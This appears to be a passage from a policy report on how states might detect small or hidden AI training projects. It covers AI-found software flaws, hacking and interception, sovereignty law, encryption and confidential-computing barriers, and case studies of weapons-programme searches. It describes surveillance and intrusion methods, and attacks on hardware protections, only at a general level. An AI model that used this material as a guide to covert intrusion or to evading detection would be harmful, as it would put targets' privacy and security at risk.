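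These advantages would probably delay a capable agency but not stop it, provided that the agency knows who the team is and the team's machines are online. A domestic agency would have an even easier time. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker, and it notes that companies will find it much harder to protect themselves in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home.

### Flaws that AI finds

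The most valuable flaws for an intruder are those the software's maker does not know about, called zero-days. Finding one used to take a skilled person weeks or months. AI has made the work much faster, and in 2026 both attackers and defenders were using it.

On 4 December, the *New York Times* reported that hackers with links to China had probably used an AI tool called Artex to break into several American government systems, including some that the CIA and FBI use. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes Artex as able to automate attacks on many organisations in rapid succession. According to Faisal's *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports* (2026), a Chinese engineer had released Artex that summer so that organisations could test their own security, and others adapted it. The CIA system held unclassified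 material, and it is unclear how much the hackers stole.

Smaller intelligence services can now obtain similar skills. In September, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with published weights and weak safeguards, had hacking abilities comparable to those of Mythos, Anthropic's own restricted model (Ahmed, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, 2026). The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned in June that AI models specialised for cyber attacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, *'Act now'*, 2026).

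If software flaws were cheaper to find, more targets would be worth an agency's effort. An agency that has one expensive way into a popular phone will save it for a foreign general or a terrorist leader. If AI can produce a replacement in a few days, the agency may be willing to use it on five engineers linked to a suspicious invoice. AI can also examine software that no human researcher would bother with, such as a program a team wrote to move files between its two servers.

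Defenders gain too, because the makers of phones, browsers and operating systems can run the same kind of search on their own products and fix what they find. A small team benefits if its devices update automatically. If it puts off updates, it is worse off than before, because each published fix helps attackers work out what the flaw was, and AI shortens the time they need to exploit it. It is uncertain which side gains more overall, but for now an intruder who has already picked a target probably has the advantage, because one unrepaired flaw may be enough to get in.

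Flaws in encryption itself would matter even more. If AI broke a widely used form of encryption, an agency might be able to read intercepted messages it had stored for years, without entering anyone's device. According to AsiaOne, the NSA said on 2 December that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread.

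### What an intrusion can cost

A target who discovers an intrusion may expose the method as well as end the access. Security companies study such cases and publish warnings, and other targets then close the same gap. An agency therefore has to decide whether spying on a suspected AI project is worth the risk of losing a method that also works against an army or an armed group. Most small projects probably do not justify that risk, unless AI keeps new methods plentiful.

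The risk of embarrassment from exposure can last for decades. After the press revealed the ownership of Crypto AG in 2020, Swiss officials filed a criminal complaint over its past exports. The government had already suspended the general export licences of the successor firms, but a parliamentary committee found no legal justification for the suspension. The committee also concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for the company's activities, even though most of the ministers concerned had never heard of the arrangement.

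An agency that keeps a flaw secret leaves everyone who uses the product exposed to it. In 2017, criminals and spies got hold of an attack on Microsoft Windows that the NSA had developed. The WannaCry malware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had already issued a fix, but many users had not installed it.

The harm from keeping a flaw secret depends on how soon somebody else finds it. A RAND study from the same year, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of a stock of zero-days within a year. If AI made rediscovery ten times as common, outsiders would find more than half of the stock in that time. The agency would get less use from each flaw and the public would be in more danger, which would strengthen the case for telling the manufacturer at once.

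Investigators can also easily blame the wrong party. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) describes how a China-linked group worked through a rapidly changing set of other people's compromised devices, so the last machine in the chain revealed little about who was controlling it. The use of a freely available tool such as Artex is also weak evidence of who is responsible. American officials were quite confident that hackers affiliated with China had entered the CIA system, according to *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (Inquisitr, 2026), but such confidence usually rests on secret evidence that outsiders cannot assess.

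The searching agency can also attribute what it finds to the wrong people. If an intruder had broken into the Tallinn team's server and was secretly training a model there, the intruder's files would sit next to the team's own, and an analyst could easily conclude that the project was the team's.

The most serious risk is escalation. An intruder who can copy a training log can often delete it too, so the victim cannot tell from the break-in alone whether the intruder intends to spy or to sabotage. Kapko reports that Volt Typhoon entered hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. American agencies said in 2024 that the group was preparing to disrupt such networks in a future conflict, which China denied.

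In AI the suspicion would be especially reasonable, because Hendrycks and colleagues openly describe spying as the first step towards disabling a rival's project. If Chinese technicians found American code on a military laboratory's training servers, their government might move the work underground or strike back before the expected attack. Breaking into a private team's laptop in Tallinn carries much less of this risk, but an agency may not know which kind of target it has entered until it has read the files.

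### Sovereignty and peacetime spying

No treaty generally forbids states from spying on one another in peacetime, and nearly all states do it, though most make it a crime for others to spy on them. Governments hold three main legal positions on whether secretly entering a computer in another country violates that country's sovereignty.

Britain takes the most permissive view. Its Attorney General argued in 2018 that sovereignty is a general principle that does not by itself prohibit cyber operations. On this view, a state breaks international law only if it breaks another rule, such as the ban on coercing another country over matters that are that country's own to decide. Copying the Tallinn engineer's messages would therefore be lawful internationally, although British agencies would still need an equipment-interference warrant under British law.

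Many other states treat sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation breaks only if its effects are serious enough. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by legal experts at the invitation of a NATO-backed research centre, takes broadly this approach. It regards peacetime cyber espionage as lawful in itself but accepts that the method used may be unlawful. Physical damage would violate sovereignty, and most of the experts thought that stopping equipment from working would too. Canada said in 2022 that cyber espionage does not breach territorial sovereignty, but a clumsy intrusion could still violate it. If the agency's software permanently disabled the team's two servers in the fifth month of a training run, Estonia would have a much stronger complaint than if it had only copied the log.

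The strictest position is that unauthorised entry is itself unlawful. France stated in 2019 that a state's unauthorised penetration of French systems may breach French sovereignty. The African Union declared in 2024 that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory is illegal, whether or not it causes harm. Under the African Union's rule, it would be illegal for a state to search even one engineer's laptop in another country without authorisation.

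How states behave fits the permissive views better. Governments routinely condemn intrusions without claiming that the spying itself was illegal. In August 2025, CISA (2025), the American cybersecurity agency, announced a joint warning from thirteen countries about Salt Typhoon and related activity. At the time, a senior FBI official criticized the targeting as indiscriminate and far outside the norms of cyber operations. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Beijing had let private contractors choose targets freely.

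That objection could also apply to a broad search for AI developers. An agency that broke into one suspect's laptop could point to a long tradition of tolerated spying, but breaking into a chip marketplace to read every customer's files would be much like what the FBI complained about. A treaty like the draft by Scher and colleagues, which accepts cyber capabilities as a means of checking compliance, would weaken such complaints among its members. It would not bind countries outside it, and an officer who broke into a computer in Tallinn could still be prosecuted under Estonian law.

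## Encrypted and on-premises projects

Hacking a computer remotely works only if the computer is connected to a network, and an order to a company works only if the company can read the data. Police and intelligence officials often say that people who defeat both methods have "gone dark", a phrase that covers four different barriers. Three are forms of encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and they differ mainly in who holds the key. The fourth is an air gap, which separates a computer from all outside networks.

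### Who can still comply with an order

| Barrier | What it hides | What stays visible | Who could still comply with an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | Content, from anyone tapping the line | Addresses, times and amounts of data | The service at the other end, for content and metadata |
| End-to-end encryption | Content, from the service as well | Account details and contacts, if the service records them | The service, for metadata; the users, for content |
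| Confidential computing | Code and data in use, from the cloud provider | The customer, the bill, the number of chips, the amount of traffic | The provider, for its records and any readable files; the customer, for the rest |
| Air gap | Everything on the machine, from anyone outside the building | Purchases, electricity use, the people involved | Sellers, banks and the electricity company, for their records; the owners, for the machine |

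Encryption in transit does little to protect data from an agency with legal power over the company at the other end, such as the Tallinn engineer's American email provider.

With end-to-end encryption, only the people communicating hold the keys. The messaging service can still answer an order for metadata, but services differ greatly in how much they keep. When a federal grand jury demanded a user's records from the developers of the messaging app Signal in 2016, the developers had only the dates on which the user opened the account and last connected.

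To get encrypted content, the state has to go to a user or a device. British law lets the authorities order a person to hand over a key, with up to two years in prison for refusing, or five in a national security case. American courts disagree on whether the constitutional right against self-incrimination protects a password. Such orders are of little use to an agency that wants to watch a project secretly, because the team would learn of the investigation.

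An on-premises project runs on hardware that it owns and houses, but that hardware is not necessarily air-gapped. Most companies with a server in a back room connect it to the internet, so an intruder may be able to reach it. Police with a warrant can enter the building and take even a disconnected machine, but its disks may be encrypted and only the owners may have the key.

### Britain's order to Apple

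Governments have tried to restrict the encryption companies offer so that the companies can still comply with orders for customers' data. The most important recent dispute concerns iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Under iCloud's standard protection, Apple encrypts customers' backups, photographs and files but keeps the keys in its own data centres. An optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, keeps most of the keys only on the customer's devices. Apple then cannot read the data those keys protect, even if a court orders it to, though it still holds the keys to iCloud mail, contacts and calendars.

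In February 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that the British government had given Apple a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act that requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that a court filing later confirmed that the first notice covered iCloud customers worldwide. Apple stopped offering its Advanced Data Protection setting to new British users the same month. It said it had never built a "backdoor or master key" and never would. It also said existing British users would have to turn the setting off themselves, because it could not do this for them.

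American politicians objected strongly, and President Trump compared the demand to something China would do. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, says the worldwide demand collapsed because of this pressure. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* lists the later events. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that Britain had withdrawn the first notice and issued a second, aimed only at British users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal then dismissed Apple's first case because circumstances had changed. Apple had filed a new case by August 2026.

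The government refused throughout to say whether Apple had received a technical capability notice. On 19 November 2026, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), three judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected that position and stated that Apple had received one. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), they inferred that the government had authorised the briefings behind some of the press reports, so confirming the notice would tell hostile readers little new. The notice's contents remain secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

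The government justifies the notice by comparing it to ordinary searches. In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), a spokesperson said that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the online world is no different. The spokesperson added that Apple had helped investigators for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". Apple questions whether the Act allows the government to regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the interference with privacy goes further than necessary.

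The Global Encryption Coalition (2025) raised the security objection in a letter whose signatories included Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption. The signatories argued that nobody can give a government access to end-to-end encrypted data without breaking the encryption for every user. They also cited a 2024 European Court of Human Rights ruling that Russia had acted disproportionately when it ordered the messaging service Telegram to hand over encryption keys.

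The comparison with a house search leaves out the harm to people whom nobody suspects. A warrant for one house does not weaken the locks on the others, but Apple can open one British customer's backups only if it holds the keys to all of them. Salt Typhoon's theft of wiretap information shows that systems built for lawful access attract spies. But the coalition's argument is strongest against a secret weakness in a product still advertised as end-to-end encrypted. Apple appears to have complied by withdrawing the feature, which leaves British users with iCloud's default protection. It is not known whether the notice requires more than that.

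For a search, the order mainly affects people like the three friends in Leeds. If they use iCloud backups, Apple can read those backups, which may include copies of messages that were end-to-end encrypted when sent. The second notice reportedly doesn't cover the engineer in Tallinn, and neither notice affects files on a team's own server. Martin recalls that two technical officials from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply change services once they knew investigators had access. That may be true of people who choose an app because their friends use it, but it is less likely to be true of software engineers.

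### Confidential computing on AI chips

A processor normally has to decrypt data before working on it, and confidential computing is meant to stop the cloud provider from copying the data at that point. The processor encrypts the customer's part of the memory with a key that the provider's software never has, and it detects attempts to alter that memory. The hardware also sends the customer a signed report, in a step called attestation, showing that the chips are genuine and running the expected software.

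*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how confidential computing works on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The protection covers the main processor, the AI chips' memory and the links between the chips. The model's weights and the data it processes should therefore stay hidden from the provider throughout.

The older H100 offers much less protection. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it encrypts data coming from the main processor but leaves its own memory and the fast links between H100s unprotected. H100s working together in confidential mode therefore have to send their data through the host computer. Google Cloud's confidential service requires a machine with a single H100, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Sixteen such machines would make a poor training cluster,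 because chips training one model usually have to combine their results several times a second. A team renting sixteen H100s for training would probably use ordinary servers, whose memory the provider can access. Blackwell chips largely remove this obstacle, though traffic between servers would still need its own encryption.

Outsiders also find it hard to check how good the protection is. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, found that the system's closed design, complexity and lack of public specifications prevented full verification.

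Researchers have broken related systems. BadRAM, described by a European team in December 2024, used altered memory modules to defeat the protection on AMD's server processors. TEE.fail, described by an American team in October 2025, recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD machines by observing the traffic between processor and memory. An attacker with such keys can forge attestation reports, and the team showed that this also undermined Nvidia's protection, which depends on the processor's. Both attacks require physical access to the server, and a cloud provider always has that access to its own machines. The manufacturers say that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks.

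American law doesn't clearly say whether a court could make a provider attack its own customer's machine. In 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court ruled on the order. A provider can much more easily hand over its billing records. Confidential computing does not affect these records, and investigators can still use them to put an upper limit on the size of a training run.

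### What the cryptographic results of 2026 changed

Several of these barriers depend on the mathematics of encryption holding up. AI systems found new attacks on cryptography during 2026, and in early December rumours spread that no encryption was safe. None of the published results would let an agency read the Tallinn team's messages.

An encrypted connection normally uses two kinds of cryptography. Public-key methods let two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key, and a symmetric cipher then uses that key to scramble the data. The most common symmetric cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which scrambles the data in at least ten rounds.

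In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on a weakened, seven-round version of AES that is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that even this attack needs 2⁸⁹ operations and 2¹⁰⁵ encryptions of data the attacker chooses. At 16 bytes each, that data would be more than a billion times all the data the world stores. The other main result in July roughly halved the effective key length of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and signatures prove who sent a message but do not hide its contents.

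*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), published in September, gives the factors of an 896-bit number from a well-known set of challenges. RSA, one of the older public-key methods, is secure only while nobody can factor the numbers used in its keys. But RSA keys in use are usually at least 2,048 bits long. By the standard formula for the best known factoring method, factoring a 2,048-bit number would take tens of billions of times as much work as factoring the 896-bit one. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) also concludes that conventional computers cannot yet factor numbers that long.

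OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October looked more alarming. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard type of logic problem, takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. Cryptographers can write the search for a cipher's key as a problem of this type, so a fast way of solving it would threaten most encryption. However, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that the algorithm brings no improvement for several other famous hard problems, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route.

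On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind new standards meant to resist quantum computers. Quantum computers would solve some problems far faster than ordinary computers, but nobody has yet built one large enough to break current encryption. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes an attack on the standards and the other three support the security of lattice methods. The attack needs a large quantum computer, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, against the current standards, it would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. The group expects improvements and recommends the highest security level each application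 can support.

Some uncertainty remains because not all the discoveries are public. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the findings behind the American officials' warning of 2 December affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI explained that these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) found no public record, as of 5 December, of anyone breaking encryption in use. An agency that learned of a weakness before the public did might be able to exploit it for a time, but outsiders cannot tell whether that has happened.

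Green expects symmetric ciphers to hold up well because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. He is less sure about public-key methods, which depend on a handful of mathematical problems that relatively few people have studied. A break there could expose traffic that an agency had recorded years earlier, but that would be of little use to an agency that wants to know about a six-month training run before it ends. For now, programming mistakes are the more practical opening, since they can expose messages even when the mathematics is sound. Anthropic's model had already found some in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use to encrypt data.

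### Three projects compared

How much these barriers matter depends on where a project is and who its members are. The following cases assume an American agency that already has a name to start from and can still use Section 702 under the existing orders. They also assume that no AI treaty or licensing law exists and that nobody suspects a crime.

The Estonian company in Tallinn rents sixteen H100s from an American cloud provider. If the team fits a certification that the surveillance court has approved, which is doubtful for a private company, the agency could use Section 702 to obtain the engineers' email and perhaps their stored files. Without Section 702, the agency has no way to compel the provider.

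A cable tap outside the United States would show when the team connected to the provider and how much data it moved, including the transfer of a finished model. Under Executive Order 12333, the agency could also break into the engineers' laptops in Tallinn without going to a court, and might find the training code, the logs and the team's plans. If the rented servers were in Virginia, entering them would probably require authority under FISA, because the executive order mainly covers collection abroad. The location of the servers would therefore affect the agency's choice of method.

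A five-person team in Montevideo, Uruguay, owns two eight-chip servers and keeps them in a rented rack near Reykjavik. The team has encrypted the disks and holds the keys. The data centre's operator knows who signed the lease, who pays and who has visited. It would also notice the servers' 20 kW power draw, because many racks of ordinary servers use less than half as much. But the operator cannot read the disks, and American law gives the agency no power over it. Icelandic authorities could order it to help only if they had grounds under their own law.

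The two servers exchange data inside the rack, so a tap on the cable to Iceland would pick up little besides encrypted logins from Montevideo. Network exploitation is the most promising method. The team runs its servers from another continent, so at least one of its computers must have a way into them, and an intruder on that computer might have the same access as its owner. American law would permit such an intrusion under Executive Order 12333. Uruguay and Iceland could both treat it as a crime, and either might regard it as a breach of sovereignty.

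The three Americans in Ohio train their model on sixteen chips they own, in a room with no outside connection. Neither FISA nor criminal law gives the government grounds to target them. Even with legal authority, the agency would have no training traffic to intercept and no connection to enter the servers through.

The three still have phones and email accounts, and they must have got their data and software from somewhere before they began. The companies that provided these may have kept records, but an investigator would need a lawful reason to demand them.

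| Method | Estonian company, American cloud | Uruguayan team, rack in Iceland | Three Americans, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled disclosure | Lawful under Section 702 if a certification fits; could yield email and perhaps stored files | Lawful on the same condition, but only for American services the team uses; the data centre is out of reach | Requires a suspected crime; sellers, banks and email providers have relevant records |
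| Interception | Lawful abroad; shows times and amounts of encrypted traffic | Lawful abroad; shows encrypted logins but no training traffic | Requires a court order for which there are no grounds; no training traffic exists |
| Network exploitation | Lawful under American law for laptops abroad; could yield code, logs and plans | Lawful under American law for laptops and servers abroad; could yield everything the team can read | Requires a court order for which there are no grounds; could reach phones but not the training servers |
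| Purchases and human sources | Former staff and business partners can explain what the project is for | The chip seller, the shipping company and data centre staff can link the team to its servers | Lawful if people talk voluntarily; could reveal who owns the chips and what they are doing |

### Purchases, recruitment and human sources in Ohio

In the third case, the FBI would depend on information from people who had sold things to the group or had seen or heard something. An air gap does not affect these sources, and the law restricts them less than it restricts surveillance.

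The chips are the most distinctive purchase, because half a million dollars' worth of AI servers is unusual for three private individuals to buy, though not for a small company. A chip dealer isn't a communications provider, so the Stored Communications Act doesn't stop it from telling the FBI about a customer without a court order. But no federal law appears to require dealers to report ordinary domestic sales, so such a lead depends on someone finding the sale strange enough to report.

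Even with a complete list of sales, investigators would need to know something about the buyers. If just 1% of the world's roughly 15.7 million H100-equivalents were in privately owned sets of sixteen, there would be about 10,000 such sets, and most would probably belong to universities and ordinary businesses.

Recruitment can supply some of that. Three old friends don't need to advertise, but anyone who can train an advanced model learned how somewhere. One of them may have left a well-paid job at an AI laboratory without explanation. They may have tried to recruit a fourth person, who declined, or asked a former colleague why a training run kept failing. These outsiders know something about the project and have less reason than its members to keep it secret.

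The law gives investigators considerable freedom to talk to people involved in these projects. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect a person who confides in someone who turns out to be an informant. Under the Attorney General's guidelines, FBI agents can interview people and use informants during an assessment, the earliest stage of an inquiry. An assessment requires an authorised purpose, such as detecting a threat to national security, but no particular evidence of wrongdoing. Agents may not open one solely because of what somebody says or believes, so a blog post supporting the development of superintelligence would not be enough on its own.

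A person close to the group could also explain what the model is for, which electricity bills and invoices cannot show. But a former friend may hold a grudge, a landlord may mistake a film studio's servers for an AI laboratory, and three people who trust one another may tell nobody. Even with an accurate account, the FBI might be able to do little more lawfully, since the project itself is legal. If the source described stolen weights or work on a weapon, however, a judge could find the probable cause that the purchase alone did not provide, and agents could then enter the room and take the servers.

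## Past searches for hidden weapons programmes

No government has published an account of a search for a secret AI project, so the nearest evidence comes from searches for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Investigators in those searches usually reached a firm answer through photographs, inspections and defectors, and seldom through intercepted messages. In one case, the police understood a programme only after its weapons had killed people.

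### Syria's reactor at Al Kibar

Between about 2001 and 2007, Syria secretly built a nuclear reactor in its eastern desert with North Korean help. The reactor could have produced plutonium for weapons. Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007, before it started running. Seven months later, American officials described the search for it in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008).

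From 2001 onwards, the United States obtained information showing contacts between Syrian officials and people from North Korea's nuclear programme. Analysts then reread older material and dated the cooperation to about 1997. By 2003 they thought the contacts were probably nuclear because of who was involved, but they did not know what the two countries were building or where. The contacts could also have been about missiles, since the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* notes that Syria and North Korea had long worked together on them.

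In 2005 the agencies received a lead on the Dayr az Zawr region and searched satellite images of it. They found a large building near the Euphrates, but nobody could tell what it was for. The outside was already complete. It had no visible power lines, large ventilation system or cooling equipment, and a false roof and thin outer walls hid the shape of the reactor hall.

Dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building during construction, provided the answer in the spring of 2007. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts to the satellite images and saw that the reactor closely resembled North Korea's at Yongbyon.

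The officials would not say how they had acquired the photographs. Two press accounts of Israel taking data from a Syrian official's computer conflict. *Der Spiegel* reported in 2009 that Israeli agents had put spyware on a laptop that a senior official left in a London hotel room in late 2006. David Makovsky wrote in the *New Yorker* in 2012 that agents had broken into the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, in March 2007 and copied his files. The Vienna account fits the American dates better, but there may have been two operations. In both accounts agents entered a room to reach the computer, so neither is evidence that remote hacking alone would have been enough.

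The role of interception is even less certain. One official reminded reporters that the agencies listen as well as take pictures, but gave no details. According to *Der Spiegel*, the NSA noticed an unusual number of telephone calls between North Korea and the Al Kibar area in 2004. If so, metadata helped to locate the site before anyone understood the satellite images. The calls stood out because very few people in that desert had reason to telephone North Korea. An AI project in Tallinn connecting to a cloud provider would be harder to notice, because thousands of people there do the same every day.

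The photographs left some questions open. The agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but at the time of the strike they had only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it. They believed the reactor was for a weapons programme, but had low confidence in the evidence for this because they had found neither work on a bomb nor a plant to separate the plutonium.

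### Iraq's enrichment work before 1991

Uranium for a bomb must be enriched, meaning that its proportion of the isotope uranium-235 is raised well above the natural level. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, Iraq investigated four enrichment methods in the 1980s and got furthest with electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses large magnets. The United States had used the same method to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

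Iraq's uranium enrichment plants were large but had produced little. *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, from the Wisconsin Project, reports that eight big separators were in limited operation at Tarmiya when the Gulf War began, with seventeen more in preparation. Iraq declared 640 grams of uranium enriched to 7.2% at one site and 685 grams enriched to 3% at another. Together they contained about 67 grams of uranium-235, while international inspectors count 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb.

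Foreign intelligence agencies still badly underestimated the programme. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, they had assumed they would detect such a large and power-hungry technology early, and neither the Americans nor the Russians believed anyone would choose such an outdated method. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* describes how Iraq also hid the purpose of its purchases from the foreign companies that supplied the parts. An agency that looked only for language models could make a similar mistake if Byrnes is right that a different kind of AI will matter more.

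In November 1990, American analysts did not expect Iraq to have a bomb until the late 1990s, partly because they had detected no formal, coordinated weapons programme. After the Gulf War, British analysts concluded that Iraq could have built one by 1993, two years earlier than they had thought. They changed their minds because of information from defectors and UN inspections; intercepts have no comparable role in the published accounts. Inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence of enrichment in the early summer of 1991, but Iraq still hid much of its work on gas centrifuges, another enrichment method, until Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons industry, defected in 1995.

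The physicist Gsponer (2001) disputes that nobody knew, writing that he had worked out Iraq's choice of enrichment method by 1979. That date is hard to reconcile with the Iraqis' account, reported in Physics Today, that they decided on a secret enrichment programme after Israel bombed their Osirak reactor in 1981. But if he was right, a specialist could recognise the method years before the agencies did.

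### The false alarm of 2002

The surprise of 1991 made analysts afraid of missing another programme. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the invasion of 2003, investigators found no such stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. *Case Study* (2005), by a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, examines the error.

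The nuclear judgment rested mainly on Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The agencies learned of the attempt in 2001 and obtained samples when a shipment was seized abroad. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely to be for rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. CIA analysts treated the rocket explanation as a probable cover story, and so came to count evidence against their theory as support for it.

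Signals intelligence did little to correct this. Intercepted messages revealed some purchases, but the commission called this information "of only marginal utility" because most of the goods also had civilian uses. AI chips present the same difficulty. The NSA could not read the communications most likely to reveal weapons work because of technical barriers and good Iraqi security. A study in 2000 had recommended that the NSA check a particular source of signals. The agency did not pursue this vigorously, and learned only in late 2002 that the Iraqis were using that means of communication.

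Better access might not have settled the matter either, because only a few of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy weapons. Messages between less senior officials could have been genuine but still misleading.

Other sources failed too. Almost everything the agencies believed about mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Several other informants said that Iraq had no banned weapons, but intelligence officers dismissed this as disinformation. Satellites photographed suspected weapons sites more than twice as often in 2002 as in 2001, but the analysts did not know how much coverage had grown and mistook some of the increase in images for an increase in activity. An agency that began filtering cable traffic for signs of AI training could make the same mistake, because the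 number of suspicious cases would rise sharply in the first year of searching even if the amount of training had not changed.

### Biopreparat and Vladimir Pasechnik

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its work on them. Much of this work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the mid-1970s and presented as civilian. The Spectator (1993) put Biopreparat's staff in the 1980s at 25,000 and its budget at 100 million roubles a year. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, nearly 50 research and production sites under Biopreparat and other civilian bodies took part, along with five military sites.

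Western governments had grounds to suspect a hidden Soviet biological weapons programme after anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk in 1979, just downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the true cause stayed hidden for years, as documents collected by the National Security Archive show. The outbreak near one military site also revealed little about the dozens of civilian institutes involved in the programme.

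In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the leading institutes, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the Soviet programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. A second senior scientist, Kanatjan Alibekov, defected in 1992 and gave more detail. Signals intelligence may have helped to check their claims, but published accounts credit the two men with revealing the programme's scale.

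Biopreparat employed thousands of people for about fifteen years before a foreign government understood it. Its staff could say they were working on vaccines or medicines, and the same laboratories could do both medical and weapons work. A defector could tell which it was because he knew the work's purpose. But Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know the highest-level military decisions, so their accounts left gaps. In a five-person AI project, any member who talked could probably describe the whole plan.

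### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the case closest in size to a small AI project. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, but that an inner circle of roughly a dozen personally carried out the attacks. In *オウム真理教*, the Japanese edition of a study based on interviews with imprisoned members, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) found that a small leadership group also did most of the important weapons work. About 100 members helped to build and run a chemical plant.

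The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began trying to make biological weapons in 1990 but failed. It did make sarin, a nerve agent, and released it in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 13 people and sending thousands to hospital.

The police did not lack a name to start from. Aum had run 25 candidates for parliament in 1990, and there had been many warnings:

- In 1989 a lawyer who had criticised the cult disappeared with his family, and one of its badges was found in their home.
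- In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling from an Aum building. The police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack.
- The same year, Australian customs officers found hydrochloric acid labelled as hand soap in members' luggage.
- In 1994 the cult released sarin near the homes of judges who were hearing a case against it.

Signals intelligence appears to have contributed nothing to uncovering the weapons, and Japan had no wiretapping statute until 1999. A court order to tap the leaders' telephones might have revealed a great deal, but no one would have sought one without first taking the warnings seriously.

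The few steps the police took had a large effect. When they arrested three leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult thought a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. Some months before the subway attack, again fearing a raid, it destroyed its purer sarin, without which the attack killed fewer people. The police then planned a raid for March 1995. Cult members in the armed forces warned the cult, and it attacked first, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995).

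Danzig and colleagues doubt that better sources would have made Aum easy to assess. The cult would have seemed bizarre and harmless to an observer who knew only of its plan to mine uranium in Australia, but formidable to one who saw only its chemical work. The team had years to study the case and help from former members, yet still had to revise its account of sarin production between editions. The team also could not establish whether the cult had tested sarin on sheep at its Australian farm. Australian police concluded that it had, based on dead animals and traces in the soil, but an independent chemist found the evidence unconvincing.

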